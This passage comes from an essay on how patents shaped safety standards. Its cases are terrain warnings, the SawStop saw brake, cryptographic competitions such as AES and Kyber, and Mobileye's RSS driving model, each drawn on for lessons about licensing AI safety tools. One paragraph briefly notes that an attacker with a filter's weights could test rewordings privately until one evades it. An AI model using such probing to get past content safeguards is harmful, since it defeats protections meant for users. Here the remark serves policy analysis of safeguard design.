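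Universal also accused Honeywell of hiding the patents while helping the FAA write the rule. Honeywell's general counsel called this "nonsense" and said the patents were public at the time. The grant dates in *Honeywell International, Inc. v. Universal Avionics Systems Corp* (U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, 2004) cast doubt on that claim. The main patent was granted in November 1998, three months after the FAA proposed the rule, and the other four between July 2000 and April 2001, after the FAA had adopted it. U.S. applications filed in those years stayed secret until grant, although a foreign version could have been published earlier. The FAA maintained that Honeywell had no duty to disclose its filings and that the agency's job was air safety, not disputes between manufacturers.

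Goodrich settled in January 2003 and kept selling its system while paying Honeywell licence fees (AIN, 2007). Later that year, the district court threw out the infringement claims against Universal and Sandel. In 2007 an appeals court revived part of the case because the lower court had misread certain terms in the patent claims, according to FindLaw's *Honeywell Int'l Inc. v. Universal Avionics Sys. Corp* (2007). Universal then settled. A jury found in December 2008 that Sandel had not infringed (AIN, *Jury*, 2008), more than three years after the deadline for fitting the equipment.

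Throughout the time aircraft owners were choosing a system, nobody could tell them whether Honeywell's rivals would be allowed to stay in business. That uncertainty probably led some owners to buy from Honeywell. Aircraft still got terrain warnings, because the law required owners to fit a system and Honeywell was willing to supply one. The patents affected prices and market shares, which was a real harm but a smaller one than having no warnings at all.

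### SawStop's table-saw brake

The user of a table saw pushes wood by hand into a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat surface. In 1999 Steve Gass, a patent attorney and amateur woodworker with a doctorate in physics, built a saw whose blade stops when it touches skin. The blade carries a small voltage. Contact with a hand changes the current, which triggers a brake that jams a piece of aluminium into the blade and stops it in less than five milliseconds. Gass tested the saw on hot dogs and then on his own finger, which needed a plaster.

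Gass and two colleagues spent several years trying to license the brake to the big saw manufacturers. The fullest account is *Statement Of Commissioner Robert S. Adler on the CPSC Proposed Mandatory Standard* (Adler, 2017), by a member of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) who supported a rule. Adler says only that the attempt "came to naught". In 2004 the inventors started making saws themselves under the name SawStop.

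In April 2003, SawStop's founders also petitioned the CPSC to require that a saw cut no deeper than an eighth of an inch into a hand approaching the blade at one foot per second. The petition specified this result without mentioning SawStop's brake, but the founders held patents on a method that could achieve it.

American law requires the CPSC to work with voluntary standards groups before it imposes a rule. For table saws, that group met at Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a testing and standards organisation. UL spent almost five years on a performance test for skin-sensing brakes, in which a surrogate finger moves towards the blade at one metre per second and the cut must be no more than 4 millimetres. Adler considered the test excellent, and the CPSC based its own draft on it. But every time UL put the technology to a vote, industry members rejected it overwhelmingly, most recently in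 March 2016, after the CPSC's staff had written in support. Manufacturers said their 2009 standard, which called for better blade guards and a device to reduce kickback, was enough. The CPSC's staff found that people were still getting hurt on saws that had both, and users have to take the guard off to make some cuts.

In April 2017 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to propose a mandatory rule. Their staff counted about 54,850 medically treated table-saw injuries a year, including roughly 11 amputations a day, and put the cost to society at $4.06 billion. They estimated that the technology could prevent or reduce the severity of 70 to 90 per cent of blade-contact injuries, and that a rule would bring net benefits of $625 million to $2.3 billion a year. About $2.86 billion of the cost was for pain and suffering, although Adler says the rule would have covered its costs without counting that.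 The staff had less success determining how many injuries involved small bench saws, mid-sized contractor saws and large cabinet saws. Two special studies had data problems, and a third was about to begin.

SawStop had promised in its petition to charge no more than 8 per cent of a saw's wholesale price, and later promised to license everybody once a rule was in force. The staff expected the fee to add $37 to $57 to the price of a typical bench saw and $187 to $223 to that of a cabinet saw. A competitor's lawyers argued that the CPSC should first obtain a FRAND commitment. Adler rejected the idea, writing that the CPSC had no power to demand one and that years of bargaining over a "reasonable" fee would replace the fixed number the staff's calculations depended on. He left open whether the agency should ask SawStop for something firmer than a pledge.

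The third study and the drafting took another six years. In October 2023 the commissioners voted 3 to 1 for a revised proposal. By then SawStop's portfolio had more than 100 patents. Commissioner Peter Feldman, who voted against the proposal, complained that the agency didn't know the status of most of them or whether anyone could license them. In his statement, attached to the CPSC's *Minutes of Commission Meeting* (2023), he warned of a monopoly.

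In February 2024, SawStop's chief executive, Matt Howard, offered to dedicate one patent to the public if the CPSC adopted the rule. Asked at a hearing about licensing the company's other patents, he said he knew of none that would hinder competitors and added, "We are not a gatekeeper." In May 2024, SawStop sued the manufacturer Felder over three patents that were not part of the offer. The CPSC's staff had identified Felder's safety system as a possible rival to SawStop's. *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) cites the suit as proof that SawStop was a gatekeeper and that a rule would cost consumers much more than the agency had assumed. The CPSC withdrew the proposal in August 2025, 22 years after the petition.

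### Did the patents block the saw rule?

Feldman and Dziak's statement supports the view that patents kept SawStop's device from becoming standard equipment. On their account, SawStop wanted the government to create a captive market. The agency would have ordered every manufacturer to reach a result that SawStop's patents covered in many ways. In return, SawStop offered one free patent and a pledge on fees. The Felder suit showed that a company that tried to comply by another route might be sued.

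Commissioner Richard Trumka, who voted for the rule in 2023, thought the patents were an excuse. In a statement attached to the same minutes, he said three companies had already sold saws with skin-sensing technology. Bosch, Hitachi, Stanley Black & Decker and Techtronic had run a joint venture to develop their own, and the CPSC's staff believed it had produced at least one commercially viable product. Trumka suspected manufacturers feared that once they sold a safer saw, anyone who lost a finger on one of their ordinary models could sue them for leaving out the brake. He added that the estimated benefits already allowed for companies having trouble getting licences.

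Neither account is complete. Trumka said only that the liability motive "might be" true, and in the same week he was still writing to the manufacturers to ask which technologies they had the right to use. The staff mentioned in their papers that patent litigation could affect the answer. The votes at UL don't establish the manufacturers' motives either, because a company that cared nothing for safety would have voted against the test, and so would one that cared a good deal but expected to pay a competitor 8 per cent on every saw.

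SawStop could have made the two explanations easier to tell apart by offering a binding licence to its whole portfolio, at a stated price, before any vote. Manufacturers who still refused could then no longer have blamed the patents. Instead, SawStop made its promises conditional on a rule and kept suing, which gave opponents a reasonable argument, whether or not it was their real one. The rule also faced threats besides the patents. The commissioners split on both votes, and Adler lists changes of membership and the loss of a quorum among the reasons for the earlier delays, so a new majority might have dropped the proposal even if every patent had been free.

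### What separates the cases

Generous licensing does not explain the results by itself. Volvo's belt was free for others to use and still needed laws and fines, while Honeywell fought its competitors for six years and its terrain warning still went into the fleet on schedule. A legal requirement fits the results better, since the coupler, the belt and the terrain warning all had one and the saw brake never did. But this leaves open why regulators could finish one rule and not another.

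The outcome seems to have depended partly on who had to agree. The Master Car Builders bought couplers and did not sell them, so they had no reason to protect a design of their own. The airlines that accepted terrain warnings were also customers. At UL, the voters who mattered were SawStop's competitors, and a yes vote would have obliged them to redesign their products and probably to pay the company that had petitioned against them. UL's test was good enough for the CPSC to adopt almost unchanged, but its quality did not change the outcome.

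The two American agencies also had different duties. The FAA could treat the patents as somebody else's problem. The CPSC had to make formal findings about the cost and availability of saws and about harm to competition, which gave SawStop's patents a place in the argument from the start. Timing made this worse. Honeywell sued two years after its rule was final, when several rivals were already selling approved systems. SawStop sued a potential rival while the commissioners were still deciding. (What a regulator can do about such an owner, for instance through performance standards or compulsory licences, is a separate question.)

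Unlike the other devices, the coupler would have been hard to sell if it had not fitted other companies' couplers, so McConway & Torley helped its own sales by releasing the shape. A shared watermark for AI-generated pictures would be similar, because a detector is of little use if it recognises only one company's pictures. A content filter is more like the saw brake because it works whether or not other companies have one, so its owner has less to gain from giving any of it away.

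Four cases cannot prove a rule, because they differ in too many ways, including the price of the device, the century and the number of people who die in a single accident without it. All four devices were also sold. A device that a patent owner suppressed from the start would have left no accident studies or hearings, so it would be missing from any list like this one.

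## How did cryptography handle patented methods when it set its standards?

Unlike couplers, seat belts and saw brakes, most AI safety tools are software. The closest software precedent is cryptography, the design of methods for keeping messages secret and proving who sent them. Buyers can't judge a cipher (a method of encryption) by its output, because a weak cipher's output looks as scrambled as a strong one's. They trust a cipher only after many strangers have tried to break it and failed. Standards bodies have therefore needed methods that anyone may attack and use, even when somebody owns them.

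### Secret keys and public methods

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learned everything about it except the key. Everyone who uses a cipher follows the same method, but each pair of correspondents chooses its own key, a string of digits that they keep secret. A 128-bit key has about 340 trillion trillion trillion possible values, far too many to try one by one.

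Keeping only the key secret has two practical advantages. Users can replace a stolen key in seconds, whereas replacing a method means changing every device that contains it. Outsiders can also search a public method for mistakes that its designers missed.

A patent is compatible with this principle because the owner has to publish the invention to get one, so cryptographers can study a patented cipher as closely as a free one. The patent causes difficulty later, when manufacturers decide whether to build the cipher into their products.

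### Schnorr's patent and the government's signature scheme

A digital signature is a number that the sender computes from a message and a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Claus Schnorr, a German mathematician, obtained a US patent on an efficient signature method in 1991. That August, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a different method, the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), as a federal standard. David Kravitz had developed DSA at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. The government owned the patent application and planned to let everyone use the method for free.

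Patents were at most part of the reason NIST chose DSA over RSA for its digital signature standard, judging by the history in the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Evolution of the Digital Signature Standard* (1994). That history differs from DSA's reputation as a way round Schnorr's patent. RSA was the obvious candidate, a patented method that large software companies had already built into their products. NIST said it passed over RSA partly because it wanted a royalty-free standard. But NIST's own staff had preferred RSA, while the NSA wanted a method that could sign messages and not encrypt them.

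Avoiding RSA did not solve the patent problem. Schnorr claimed that DSA infringed his patent, which ran until 2008, and the government had no rights in that patent. A partnership called Public Key Partners controlled licensing for Schnorr's patent, RSA and several older Stanford patents. In June 1993 NIST proposed to settle the dispute by giving the partnership an exclusive licence to DSA.

Under the plan, personal, noncommercial and government users would have paid nothing. Companies would have paid up to 5 per cent of software prices and 2.5 per cent of hardware prices, with a lower rate on any part of a price above $1,000. After three years, businesses that certified signatures for a fee would also have owed $1 a year for each certificate. Walker (1993) circulated the official notice in *DSS Patent Settlement* and complained that NIST had held a public forum the week before without discussing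 the plan.

Most potential users objected, and the Clinton administration concluded that digital signatures would not spread widely unless the method was free. NIST issued the standard in May 1994 without a deal, having decided that the infringement claims were not valid. Because NIST could waive fees only on its own patent and not on Schnorr's, users bore the risk that it was wrong. According to Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (1996), NIST offered to help defend users against a patent owner's lawsuit only if they were using DSA for a government contract. Schneier also doubted that an international company would adopt a method that might be legal in some countries and infringe a patent in others.

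### OCB, CCM and Wi-Fi

By 2001 researchers had broken Wi-Fi's original security system, and IEEE 802.11, the group responsible for the Wi-Fi standard, needed a replacement. The group's draft included OCB, which Phillip Rogaway of the University of California, Davis, had designed. OCB is a mode, a method for applying a cipher to messages longer than the short blocks the cipher handles. It encrypts a message and computes a tag that reveals tampering, with about half the work of doing the two separately.

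Rogaway had applied for a patent that he believed covered OCB. In May 2001 he gave the IEEE the usual FRAND promise, that he would license it on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and Rogaway (2002) reminded Wi-Fi manufacturers of it. This wasn't enough, because he could make promises only about his own patent. Ferguson, Housley and Whiting (2001) told the group in a presentation that Virgil Gligor and Charanjit Jutla of IBM also believed their pending patents covered OCB. No patent office had yet settled what any of the three could claim. Ferguson and his colleagues also pointed out that words like "fair" are subjective, especially once a standard is finished, and recommended avoiding patents wherever a workable free method existed.

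They then designed CCM, which combines two older, unpatented techniques: counter mode, which encrypts, and CBC-MAC, which computes the tag. CCM runs the cipher about twice as often as OCB, but the program can be smaller, and in many devices the extra work doesn't matter. CCM became the mandatory method for Wi-Fi. *OCB Authenticated Encryption* (Krovetz and Rogaway, 2014) records that OCB remained in the standard as an optional component. But a manufacturer that had to build CCM anyway had little reason to add OCB.

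The same argument came up in another IEEE group. A message to its mailing list, *algorithm choices*, called OCB "clearly superior" technically but favored CCM as the default, because makers of simple, cheap devices might not be able to afford negotiations with three patent owners.

Rogaway later loosened his terms. By 2013 he offered free licences for open-source software and for most non-military software, and charged a small one-time fee in some other settings. Two of the licences ended for anyone who sued somebody else for using OCB. In *OCB is Free* he calls this approach "ineffective" and says he deliberately stopped paying the fees that kept his patents in force. *OCB patents are abandoned; freely usable* (Rogaway, 2021) announced the decision to other cryptographers in February 2021. A day later, *OCB statement from Rogaway* (Werner, 2021) suggested that OpenPGP, a standard for encrypted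 email, might now make OCB mandatory. A patent applied for in 2001 would have been close to expiry by then anyway.

The Wi-Fi group could reject OCB because it had a slower but adequate substitute. The CPSC, which wanted table saws to stop on contact with skin, had no similarly proven, patent-free way to do this. An AI developer whose patented filter is slightly better than the free ones is probably in Rogaway's position, and even a sincere promise of fair terms may not persuade anyone to adopt the filter.

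### The AES competition, step by step

In 1997 NIST began looking for a successor to its 1977 encryption standard. This time it dealt with patents before choosing a method. NIST's *Announcing Request for Candidate Algorithm Nominations for the Advanced Encryption Standard* (1997) set out most of the procedure, which became a model for its later competitions.

1. NIST published draft requirements in January 1997, took comments, and issued the final call in September. A candidate had to encrypt blocks of 128 bits with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. NIST refused classified and proprietary submissions.
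2. Submitters listed every patent and patent application that they knew might cover their design. Each owner of a listed patent had to promise, in writing, an irrevocable royalty-free licence to any interested party if NIST chose the design. The promise extended to any other patent of the same owner that turned out to be necessary. The owners of losing designs kept all their rights.
3. Submitters supplied a full specification, an account of known weaknesses, and reference code that put clarity ahead of speed. They allowed anyone to use the code for evaluation.
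4. NIST announced 15 candidates in August 1998 and invited the public to attack them. It did not plan to do any codebreaking of its own. In August 1999, after the first round, it cut the field to five. In the second round it received 136 sets of comments on the finalists and put them all on its website.
5. In October 2000 NIST selected Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001), in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*, explain the choice in detail.
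6. Programmers who build the cipher check their work against test vectors, which are inputs paired with the correct outputs. Submitters had supplied these along with their designs. In one required set the message is all zeros and the key contains a single 1, which moves through every position in turn, so a 128-bit key gives 128 tests. A program that mishandles any one of those key bits will probably get an answer wrong.
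7. A manufacturer sends its finished product to an accredited laboratory, which runs tests of this kind and reports to NIST. If the product passes, NIST issues a certificate. A related programme, which NIST runs with the Canadian government, examines the rest of the product, including how it stores keys.

The laboratory only has to confirm that the product implements AES correctly, because trying to break the cipher was the public's job in the fourth step. This makes certification fairly cheap and repeatable, but a product can give every correct answer and still leak its key through its power consumption or response time. NIST's *Third Round Status Report* (2022) acknowledges that most research on such leaks has come after a cipher became a standard.

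Under both NIST's licence condition and SawStop's offer to the CPSC, the owner owed nothing unless the government chose its method. But the AES promise, unlike SawStop's, was signed and irrevocable, cost users nothing, and covered all the owner's necessary patents. NIST also had 14 other candidates, while the CPSC had no rival bidder.

Submitters could not waive patents that belonged to other people, so NIST asked the public to report any patent that might cover a finalist. It warned that it might use antitrust law against owners who failed to disclose a patent and later sued users of AES. The FAA, by contrast, had taken the view that Honeywell had no duty to disclose its filings. NIST also considered choosing several ciphers, partly so that users would have a spare if someone claimed a patent on one. Manufacturers replied that customers would expect them to build all the ciphers, which would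 expose them to more patent claims. NIST chose only one cipher. According to Nechvatal and colleagues, patents played no part in the choice of Rijndael, but NIST still planned to warn users that some patents might apply.

Fifteen teams from 12 countries, among them IBM and RSA Laboratories, accepted these terms without payment. A company that has spent heavily on a safety filter might see less to gain from giving it away. Nobody has yet tested this with a comparable call for submissions of AI safety tools.

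### Kyber and the patents of outsiders

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and the other public-key methods in common use. In 2016 NIST opened a competition to replace them, under a softer rule on patents. NIST's *Intellectual Property Statements / Agreements / Disclosures* (2017) gives a strong preference to methods that owners would license without compensation, but it does not exclude others if there are technical reasons to use them.

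In July 2022 NIST selected Kyber, a method by which two computers agree on a secret key over an open line. Outsiders held patents that might cover it. One group of patents belonged to the French national research centre, CNRS, and the University of Limoges, and another, linked to the mathematician Jintai Ding, belonged to an American company. The cryptographers Lyubashevsky and Stehlé argued that CNRS's patent did not cover Kyber and that CNRS had contradicted its own claim in an earlier dispute. *Patent update*, a message to NIST's mailing list, proposed putting off Kyber and similar methods until 2033, when both main patents would have expired.

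NIST instead negotiated with the patent owners and announced that if they had not signed by the end of 2022, it might choose a rival called NTRU, whose US patents had entered the public domain in 2007. NTRU was somewhat slower but acceptable for most uses, so the threat was believable. CNRS and the university signed on July 5, 2022, and NIST later confirmed that all the parties had signed.

NIST took an exclusive licence on unusual terms, with agreements that pass its benefits on to anyone who builds or uses Kyber as NIST publishes it. According to NIST's summary of the licences, users pay no royalties and the owners can't revoke the grant. The grant also binds anyone who later acquires the patents, whereas Volvo's informal gift of the seat belt left that point open. NIST's agreement with the American company provides for a payment from federal funds.

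The agreements cover only the version of Kyber that NIST standardised. The American agreement excludes any change to the method's parameters, so a developer who wanted a modified version would need separate permission. That is tolerable for a cipher, which ought to stay the same for decades. But developers retrain content filters whenever users find a way past them, so a licence for an AI safety tool would have to cover later versions too.

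NIST could also license only the patents it knew about. Slides from the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, describe the list as what NIST "believes are the patents" on Kyber. The negotiations also took time. According to *patent timeline*, a chronology by the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, NIST said in April 2022 that legal and procedural steps, not technical questions, were delaying its decision.

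### Where the comparison with AI safety fails

A standards body could use the licensing steps of these competitions for AI with few changes. It could require everyone who proposed a filter or a watermark to sign an irrevocable licensing promise while the body still had alternatives. The testing steps would be much harder to copy because they depend on two things that ciphers have and AI safeguards mostly lack.

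Cryptography has exact specifications and a clear definition of failure. AES fixes the output for every possible message and key, so two correct programs always agree. For signature schemes, NIST assumes that an attacker can obtain signatures on any messages they like. If the attacker can then produce a valid signature on a new message, using fewer computing resources than the scheme's designers claimed would be needed, the scheme has failed. Rainbow, a signature scheme, survived two rounds of NIST's competition but failed in the third, when an attack recovered a private key at its lowest security level in a little over two days on a single laptop. NIST dropped it. Experts disagree about how to measure the resources an attack needs, for example how much weight to give computer memory, but they agree on what an attack has to achieve.

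Nobody has a comparable definition for a chatbot's content filter. Whether an answer about drug doses is dangerous may depend on whether a nurse or a poisoner is asking. Every filter lets some bad answers through, so one failure doesn't prove a filter worthless, and its measured failure rate depends on who chose the test questions. Test vectors could show that two copies of a filter give the same scores, but not that the scores are right. An open competition could usefully rank filters, but a filter unbeaten during the contest might still fail against a trick invented later.

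Publishing the details of an AI safety filter helps attackers more than publishing the details of a cipher. An attacker who knows how AES works still has to find the key, but one who has a filter's weights can try millions of rewordings on a private computer until one gets through, without the developer noticing. Cryptographers also attacked the AES candidates before anyone depended on them, whereas AI companies usually have their safeguards in use already, so a published attack may work the same day.

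### Can secrecy be confined to keys and test items?

Advocates of openness can reply that Kerckhoffs wanted the secret to be small and easy to replace, and did not ask for everything to be public. A developer could publish its method, the rules its filter enforces and its validation protocol, and withhold only the items that lose their value when they leak. These include the secret keys of a watermark such as Google's SynthID and hidden test questions for AI models, which an evaluator can replace by writing new ones.

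This is a good answer for watermarks and tests, though an attacker may learn something about a watermark by querying its detector many times. It is weaker for filters, because the weights would have to serve as the key. Cryptographic keys are random, so an attacker who discovers one learns nothing about the next. But filters trained the same way on similar data tend to share blind spots, so an attack on one often works on another. Retraining a filter after a leak also costs far more than choosing a new key, and may leave the old weakness in place.

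## Can one company's safety model become a neutral standard? The case of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are one of the few areas of AI where a company has tried to define failure almost as exactly as cryptographers define a broken cipher. In 2017 Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems that Intel had just bought, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for deciding when a car is in danger and what it must then do. Mobileye invited the industry to use RSS. Intel published reference code and chaired a group to write a standard, which came out in 2022 and did not require RSS.

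### What RSS asks of a car

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue that test driving alone can't establish that a car is safe. They estimate that it would take about 30 billion miles to support a claim of one death per billion hours, and engineers would have to start again whenever they changed the planning software. They wanted rules that they could prove safe mathematically.

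RSS is meant to ensure that a self-driving car never causes an accident. No rule can guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop others from hitting it. RSS expresses five common-sense rules mathematically: keep a safe distance from the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on the right of way when somebody else fails to yield, take care where the view is blocked, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

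An AI planner proposes a manoeuvre, and a separate checker compares it with the RSS rules. Intel engineer Jack Weast calls this arrangement "doer-checker" in his slides, *An Open, Transparent, technology neutral Industry-driven Approach to Safety*. A company can therefore keep its planner secret and still use a published checker.

### The minimum following distance

The first rule applies to one car following another in the same lane. The smallest safe gap between them is

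d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- d, the gap in metres between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car
- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars in metres per second
- ρ (rho), the rear car's response time in seconds
- a, the most the rear car might accelerate during that time, in metres per second squared (m/s²)
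- b_min, the braking that the rear car must at least apply afterwards, in m/s²
- b_max, the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car, in m/s²

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, assuming the worst case, that it is still speeding up. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last is the front car's stopping distance, which the formula subtracts because the front car keeps moving while it brakes.

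Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8. The minimum gap is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

When the gap shrinks below d, the rear car must make what RSS calls the proper response. It may keep accelerating at up to a during the response time, but must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that this prevents a collision starts from the first moment the gap becomes unsafe, which must come before any collision. At that moment the rear car still has just enough room to stop, even if the front car brakes at b_max. If the rear car responds properly, it gets back to a safe gap or stops without a collision, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe. The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max.

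Because Mobileye published the definitions, outsiders could check the argument. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that the rules for distance along the road prevent collisions. The project also generated Python code from the verified model and used it to look for discrepancies with a driving simulator.

### The policy inside the parameters

Raising b_min from 4 to 6 m/s² in the same example cuts the required gap from about 40 metres to 22. If every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum gap, a lane would carry about 1,600 cars an hour with the longer gap and 2,700 with the shorter one. But the rear car would have to brake at 6 m/s² whenever the gap closes. Braking that hard is less comfortable for passengers, leaves the driver behind less time to react, and may be impossible on ice.

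The value of b_max is just as contentious, because the rear car can't determine how hard the front car can brake. Weast's figures for maximum braking range from 8.19 m/s² for a 1996 Honda Civic to 12.57 for a 2018 Porsche 911 GT3. With b_min back at 4, the gap is 41 metres if b_max is set for the Civic and 49 if it is set for the Porsche. With no limit on b_max, the rear car has to allow for the front car stopping instantly, and the gap grows to 65 metres.

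Each of these distances is a tradeoff between crash risk and traffic flow, and mathematics can't settle which is right. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that regulation should set the values. Companies would have an interest in the outcome, since a maker of cars with excellent brakes could accept a high b_min that a competitor's cars could not meet. Setting the parameters therefore gives at least as much influence over how cars behave as owning the formula.

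### Intel's reference code

Intel's C++ library, ad-rss-lib, implements part of RSS. The car's software supplies a list of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. The library checks the distance to each one separately, both along the road and across it, and keeps the strictest result in each direction. It then returns limits on the car's acceleration, which other software has to enforce.

The library handles roads with several lanes, intersections, pedestrians and open areas without lanes. It does not implement the fourth and fifth rules, which cover blocked views and evasive manoeuvres. Intel's *ad-rss-lib Realization* explains that the library has no information about the free space around the car, so it can't determine whether a swerve would take the car off the road or into an obstacle. The library restricts movement towards the danger and leaves evasive manoeuvres to the planner.

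The library also contains no fixed parameter values, so the user has to supply them. Two companies' cars could run identical code and travel at the same speed, with one keeping 40 metres from the car ahead and the other 22, and both companies could truthfully say they used RSS.

Intel released the library under LGPL 2.1, an open-source licence that lets companies use the code in closed products but contains no express patent grant. The Chinese company Baidu included the library in its driving platform, Apollo. It is unclear how actively Intel still maintains the code. The newest operating system on Intel's list for regular testing is Ubuntu 22.04, although the next long-term version came out in April 2024.

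### The dispute with Nvidia

In March 2019 the chipmaker Nvidia announced its own model, the Safety Force Field (SFF), and presented it as the first of its kind. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, one of the three inventors of RSS, accused Nvidia of copying. Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019) matches the two models term by term: the "proper response" in RSS is a "safety procedure" in SFF, a "dangerous situation" is an "unsafe situation", and the "danger threshold" is a "critical moment". Shashua also said that Nvidia had approached Mobileye in 2018 about working together and then backed out.

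Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied the next day at a conference in Tel Aviv. He said he greatly respected Shashua but that "he is wrong in this matter" (Baumer, 2019, *Nvidia and Mobileye Have the Same Goal, Different Approaches, Says Nvidia CEO*). Huang agreed that both companies used mathematics to keep cars from causing accidents, but said their methods differed.

In *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (2019), Nistér, Lee and colleagues give some support to each side. Their treatment of one car following another is very close to RSS. The rear car must start braking while it could still stop in time if the front car braked as hard as possible. They also quote the third RSS rule, "Right of way is given, not taken", and call it correct, so they had probably read Mobileye's work. But they cite a fuller Nvidia paper on SFF dated 2017, the year Mobileye published RSS.

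The models differ more when steering matters. SFF calculates the region of space and time each vehicle needs to stop, and requires drivers to keep those regions from overlapping. Nistér and colleagues argue that a model that measures distances along and across the road separately, as RSS does, would forbid a car from edging diagonally into a slow, crowded lane. SFF also leaves response time out of its basic constraint. A car with slow sensors has to start braking earlier, but an observer can judge its behaviour without knowing how slow they are. Shashua's best criticism was that nobody could build or evaluate the model without a safety procedure, and Nvidia had published only one simple example of one.

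Mobileye's position was also awkward because Shashua wrote that the safety of automated vehicles "should not be proprietary", but ended the same article by saying that Mobileye had obtained intellectual property rights to protect its investment in RSS. It is not surprising if a company responds to a public invitation to improve a model by building its own version. The article did not address the separate question of whether doing so infringes a patent.

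### How the IEEE project changed

Nine months later the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the body behind the Wi-Fi standard, approved a project, IEEE 2846. Intel's *IEEE to Define a Formal Model for Safe Automated Vehicle Decision-Making* (2019) announced that Weast would chair the working group and that RSS would be its starting point. Intel expected a first version within a year. Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS* suggested that the standard might vindicate RSS against Nvidia's model, or at least remove politics from the debate.

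The group first met in January 2020 at an Intel campus in San Jose, where Intel presented RSS and Nvidia presented SFF. The minutes, published by IEEE (2020), list Arm, Baidu, Qualcomm and others among the first members, while Waymo, Google's sister company, was still undecided. They also record a proposal to agree on reasonable assumptions separately from any one model, because nearly all formal models need such assumptions.

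The group adopted that proposal. By June 2020 it had rewritten the project's title and scope around assumptions and elected a vice-chair from Waymo and a secretary from Uber, according to IEEE's *March - June 2020 Status Report*. It was also reviewing RSS, SFF and a third approach, Rulebooks, to find what they had in common. IEEE's *July - December 2020 Status Report* lists as additional members the self-driving companies Aurora and Nuro, and NIST, which ran the AES competition.

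| | Plan, December 2019 | Standard, April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | A mathematical model of safe driving | A minimum set of assumptions about other road users |
| Role of RSS | Starting point | No required role |
| Testing | A method and tools for checking vehicles | Guidance on checking whether a model considers the assumptions |
| Parameter values | Adjustable by local governments | Left open |

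In one of the group's first scenarios, a pedestrian crosses the street. The developer of a safety model has to consider how fast the person might walk, speed up, turn and react, but may use RSS, SFF or something else to decide how the car responds. IEEE makes only the assumptions normative. The list of features that good models share, the checking methods and the worked examples are informative. The standard does not cover errors in what the car sees, and it expressly does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

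The minutes give a technical reason for the change, but the change also spared the group from choosing between two members' patented models. As a result, the standard settles much less. It requires a developer to assume something about how hard the car ahead can brake, but doesn't specify whether to assume the Civic or the Porsche. The rear car's own braking, b_min, is not an assumption about other road users. A recommended practice from IEEE (2024) describes ways to choose values and to test them by examining how the model then behaves. Developers therefore at least have a common procedure for defending their numbers.

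Intel's influence on the group also declined. IEEE's *June 2022 Status Report* records that Weast stepped down for a new post at Intel and that Waymo's Francesca Favaro became acting chair. Staff from Waymo and the Japanese parts maker Denso led the follow-on projects, according to IEEE's *February 2024 Status Report*. By then the group had published a white paper applying the standard's assumptions to three safety models.

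### Mobileye's patents and the promise to the IEEE

Mobileye began applying for patents before it published RSS. The European Patent Office's *Navigational System with Imposed Liability Constraints* (2019) traces one European application to filings of December 2016 and August 16, 2017, the month the RSS paper appeared. In November 2021 the American patent office granted Mobileye *Navigation based on liability constraints*, which names the paper's three authors as the inventors, and it granted a second patent with the same title in August 2022. A further application, *Systems and Methods for Navigating with Safe Distances* (Adelman, Cohen and colleagues, 2021), also names all three. The titles, dates and inventors tie these filings to RSS, but only the claims could show whether using the distance formula would infringe.

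At the January 2020 meeting, IEEE staff asked whether anyone held relevant patents. Intel declared granted and pending patents on RSS, and Nvidia declared pending ones on SFF. Both promised to file letters of assurance, the forms in which patent owners tell IEEE what licences they will offer. According to a letter from the U.S. Department of Justice, owners have the same three options as under the ITU policy, and can also promise not to enforce their essential patent claims. The minutes don't record which option either company planned to choose. IEEE lists the letters it receives in a public register, but does not judge whether the terms are reasonable or search for patents that owners haven't declared.

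Even a generous letter might do little for a company that wants to use RSS. IEEE, like W3C, counts a patent claim as essential only if there is no feasible way to implement the normative text without infringing it. The normative part of IEEE 2846 calls for developers to consider assumptions, which they can do with SFF or a model of their own, so a claim on RSS's way of calculating distances or responding to danger is probably not essential. The working group may therefore have left RSS outside the licensing promise by making the standard neutral.

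Mobileye could remove the doubt by granting a public patent licence to anyone who implements RSS, whether or not they follow the IEEE standard. Its current RSS page explains the rules but gives no patent terms. Mobileye's *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS* (2023) calls the model "open" and attaches a trademark symbol to its name. These are compatible because a trademark protects the name and not the mathematics, but a developer can infer from "open" only that the formulas are public.

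### Use of RSS and the standard in 2025 and 2026

RSS had more direct success in China. The China ITS Industry Alliance adopted a standard, numbered 0116-2019, that is based on RSS and includes its minimum safe distance, dangerous situations and proper responses. Mobileye also cites ISO, the international standards organisation, which adopted a paper on automated driving by Intel and ten other companies as a technical report. Mobileye says the paper includes RSS in its section on planning.

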